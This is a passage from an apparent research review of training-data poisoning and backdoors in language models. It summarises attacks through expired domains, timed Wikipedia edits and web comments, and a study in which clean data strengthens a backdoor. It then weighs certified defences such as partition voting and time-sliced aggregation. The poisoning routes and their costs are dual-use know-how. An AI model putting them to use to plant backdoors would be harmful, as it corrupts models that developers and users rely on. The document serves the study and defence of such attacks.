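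Clean training sometimes removes a backdoor, but the results of Hu and colleagues show that a developer can't count on this. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned GPT-3.5 models on 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the success rate of the German backdoor fell below 30%. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia.

### How much web text an outsider can control

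An attacker also has to get the poison into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. One works because many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and replace the images. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

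Researchers simulated a poisoning attack on their own copy of a public dataset, in which the attacker could replace images but could not change their captions. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

The other way was through Wikipedia. Developers usually train on its official snapshots, and the researchers could predict when a snapshot would record each article. An attacker could edit an article just before then, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even if a moderator reversed it minutes later. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training set for language models.

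Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to attack two of the datasets and found none. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers added checksums to six of the ten datasets. Checksums can detect changes made to a file after the maintainers listed it, but not poisoning that happened before then.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a reader's comment on an ordinary web page would end up in a training set. The study found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived a standard set of quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of a recent open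 training set.

The true share could be lower, because the researchers posted nothing on real websites and many sites block automated comments. They estimate that an attacker would have to try to poison 100,000 to a million pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a training set.

They also tested whether short, comment-like texts could make a model favor one company over its competitor. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised the preference for the attacker's choice from 52.5% to 63.7%. After clean fine-tuning, the poisoned model was only 2.3 percentage points above a clean one. Larger models kept less of the bias after fine-tuning, whereas the command backdoor grew stronger with model size. The two studies tested different behaviors and trained their models differently, so it isn't clear which pattern would hold for much larger models.

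### What a pretraining certificate would require

Under DPA, certifying a prediction against 250 inserted documents requires splitting the training data into about 500 slices, even if every base model agrees. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 slices leaves 520 million for each base model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while a 13-billion-parameter model needs 500 times as much.

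In principle, more data would solve this problem, because the certified count grows with the training set while the number of documents the attacker needs stays about the same. Giving each of 500 base models its own 260 billion tokens would take 130 trillion tokens. The certificate could then cover 250 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, or about 0.0000003% of the text. So even a tiny certified fraction can be enough against an attacker with a fixed number of documents.

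Smaller base models would make this more practical. Training 500 models with 600 million parameters each would take 6 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the whole ensemble would need about as much compute as one 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. But the voting models would be much weaker, and the certificate would cover 250 documents only if all 500 models agreed. If the winning token led by 40% of the votes, the developer would need 1,250 slices to cover the same 250 documents.

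A larger training set doesn't help against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the web. To tolerate poisoning of 0.13% of pages, DPA would have to train each of its models on fewer than 385 pages, however large the full training set was, and that is too little text to produce a useful language model.

For the gibberish attack, DPA's assumption that one poisoned document controls a base model is far too pessimistic, since even 100 documents failed against the smallest models. Suppose someone could prove that a base model's answer stays the same unless its slice contains more than 100 poisoned documents. An attacker with 250 documents could then change at most two votes. Five models, each trained on a slice of 52 billion tokens, would be enough to keep the majority answer unchanged, provided all five would agree without the poison. But no existing method can prove anything like this for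 networks of that size. A better attack might also need fewer than 100 documents. In theory, a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in some undefended models.

### Why fine-tuning is easier to protect

The table shows how many slices DPA would need to cover the poison used in four of these attacks. The counts hold if the base models all agree and each poisoned example reaches only one slice.

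| Attack | Training set | Poison used | Slices needed | Data in each slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 260 billion tokens | 250 documents | 500 | 520 million tokens |
| Attacker's command (Hu and colleagues) | 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 documents | 1 million | 100,000 tokens |
| One misclassified image (Carlini and colleagues) | 408 million captioned images | 1,000 images | 2,000 | 204,000 images |
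| Answers in German after fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | 100,000 examples | 90 examples | 180 | 556 examples |

A slice of 556 examples is small, but the tool-choosing models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* needed only 100 examples each. Their median radius of 249 exceeds the 90 examples in the German attack, even if each altered example counts as two changes.

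The comparison is encouraging but indirect. Choosing a tool is a much narrower task than answering questions, and the tests on open-ended replies stopped at nine changes. The certificates also don't cover backdoors planted during pretraining, which could be present in every base model.

### When the fraction matters

Some attackers may want to make a model worse in general rather than plant a backdoor, and the poisoned fraction is then a better measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different fractions of corrupted text and measured their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity rose above a clean model's by an amount roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned fraction.

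The researchers proved that under standard smoothness assumptions this power would generally be two, so halving the poisoned fraction would cut the damage to a quarter. In their experiments, the power wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training length. A developer can't use one fixed formula to convert a poisoned fraction into a loss of quality, but adding clean data still reduces this kind of damage.

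Adding clean data can make a backdoor work. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

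Longer training wasn't the reason, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the model work out what the German goes with. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, and the model mostly links German to the task. Clean lists show the same task without the name or any hidden preference for German, so the model links German to the name instead. In their simplified regression model, the strength of the backdoor is

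*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n*_c)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The similarity *q* is 1 if the clean examples involve exactly the same task and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With the values they chose for illustration (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With only 100 poisoned examples, it can't exceed about 6%, however much clean data the developer adds.

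In the experiments, too, the attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, about 500 among 100,000 clean ones. The effect also appeared outside language models, in a small classifier of handwritten digits. There, 500 poisoned images made a trigger work on 9.8% of test digits from classes that the attacker hadn't poisoned, and adding 9,000 clean images raised this to 60.5%.

The number and fraction of poisoned examples are therefore not enough to predict whether an attack will succeed. A developer who fine-tunes a model on only the suspicious batch of data may also find no problem. Vote certificates remain valid regardless of what the clean data contain.

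Slicing might weaken this kind of attack, because each model is trained on fewer poisoned examples. If a developer divided the 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists into 20 slices, each slice would contain about 250 poisoned lists, which is probably too few for the attack to work. Clarke and colleagues didn't test this, and they tried language models only in fine-tuning, so the effect may not hold in pretraining.

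### Limiting the attacker's time

An attacker who can keep posting online may eventually exceed any limit on the number of poisoned examples. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) therefore proposes limiting an attack's earliness and duration instead. Earliness is the time from the start of the attack to the end of data collection, and duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. Within these limits, the attacker may insert or delete any number of examples but can't falsify dates.

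Their defense, temporal aggregation, slices the training data by time. In the simplest version, the developer trains one model on each month's data, and the latest 24 models vote. An attack that began five months before data collection ended can affect only the last five models. If all 24 agree, the prediction is safe against any attack that began up to 11 months before collection ended (12 if the winner would also win a tie).

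Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, published between 2012 and 2017 in 41 categories. Each month's models classified the following month's headlines. The best undefended model was right 54.1% of the time. With 24 monthly models, the defense lost little accuracy and certified a sizable share of the headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The certified durations are shorter because the attacker can choose when to act, and the proof has to cover every possible timing. A six-month attack, for example, could have ended a year ago.

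Eleven months of headlines make up almost half of the 24 models' training data, far more than the roughly 1% that DPA can tolerate at best in most settings. But the certificate gives little protection against a patient attacker, who could, in the worst case, control a majority of the models by planting one headline a month for 13 months.

Training on small slices reduces accuracy only a little on this task, partly because the news changes quickly. A single model trained on the latest month was slightly more accurate than one trained on the latest 12 months, which was right 53.2% of the time. For travel headlines, where older examples stay useful, the longer period raised accuracy from 52.3% to 62.3%. The base models also relied on a pretrained language model, and the certificate holds only if that model is clean.

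The dates have to be reliable too. If an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces an old image, or adds a comment to an old page, the original publication date is wrong for the new content. A developer could use download dates instead, but would have to collect data continuously. If the developer downloads everything in the same month, it all falls into one slice and the vote offers no protection.

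Splitting pretraining data by time would leave too little data in each slice, as other ways of splitting it would. If 260 billion tokens were collected evenly over ten years, each of the 120 monthly slices would hold about 2.2 billion tokens, enough to train a model with roughly 110 million parameters.
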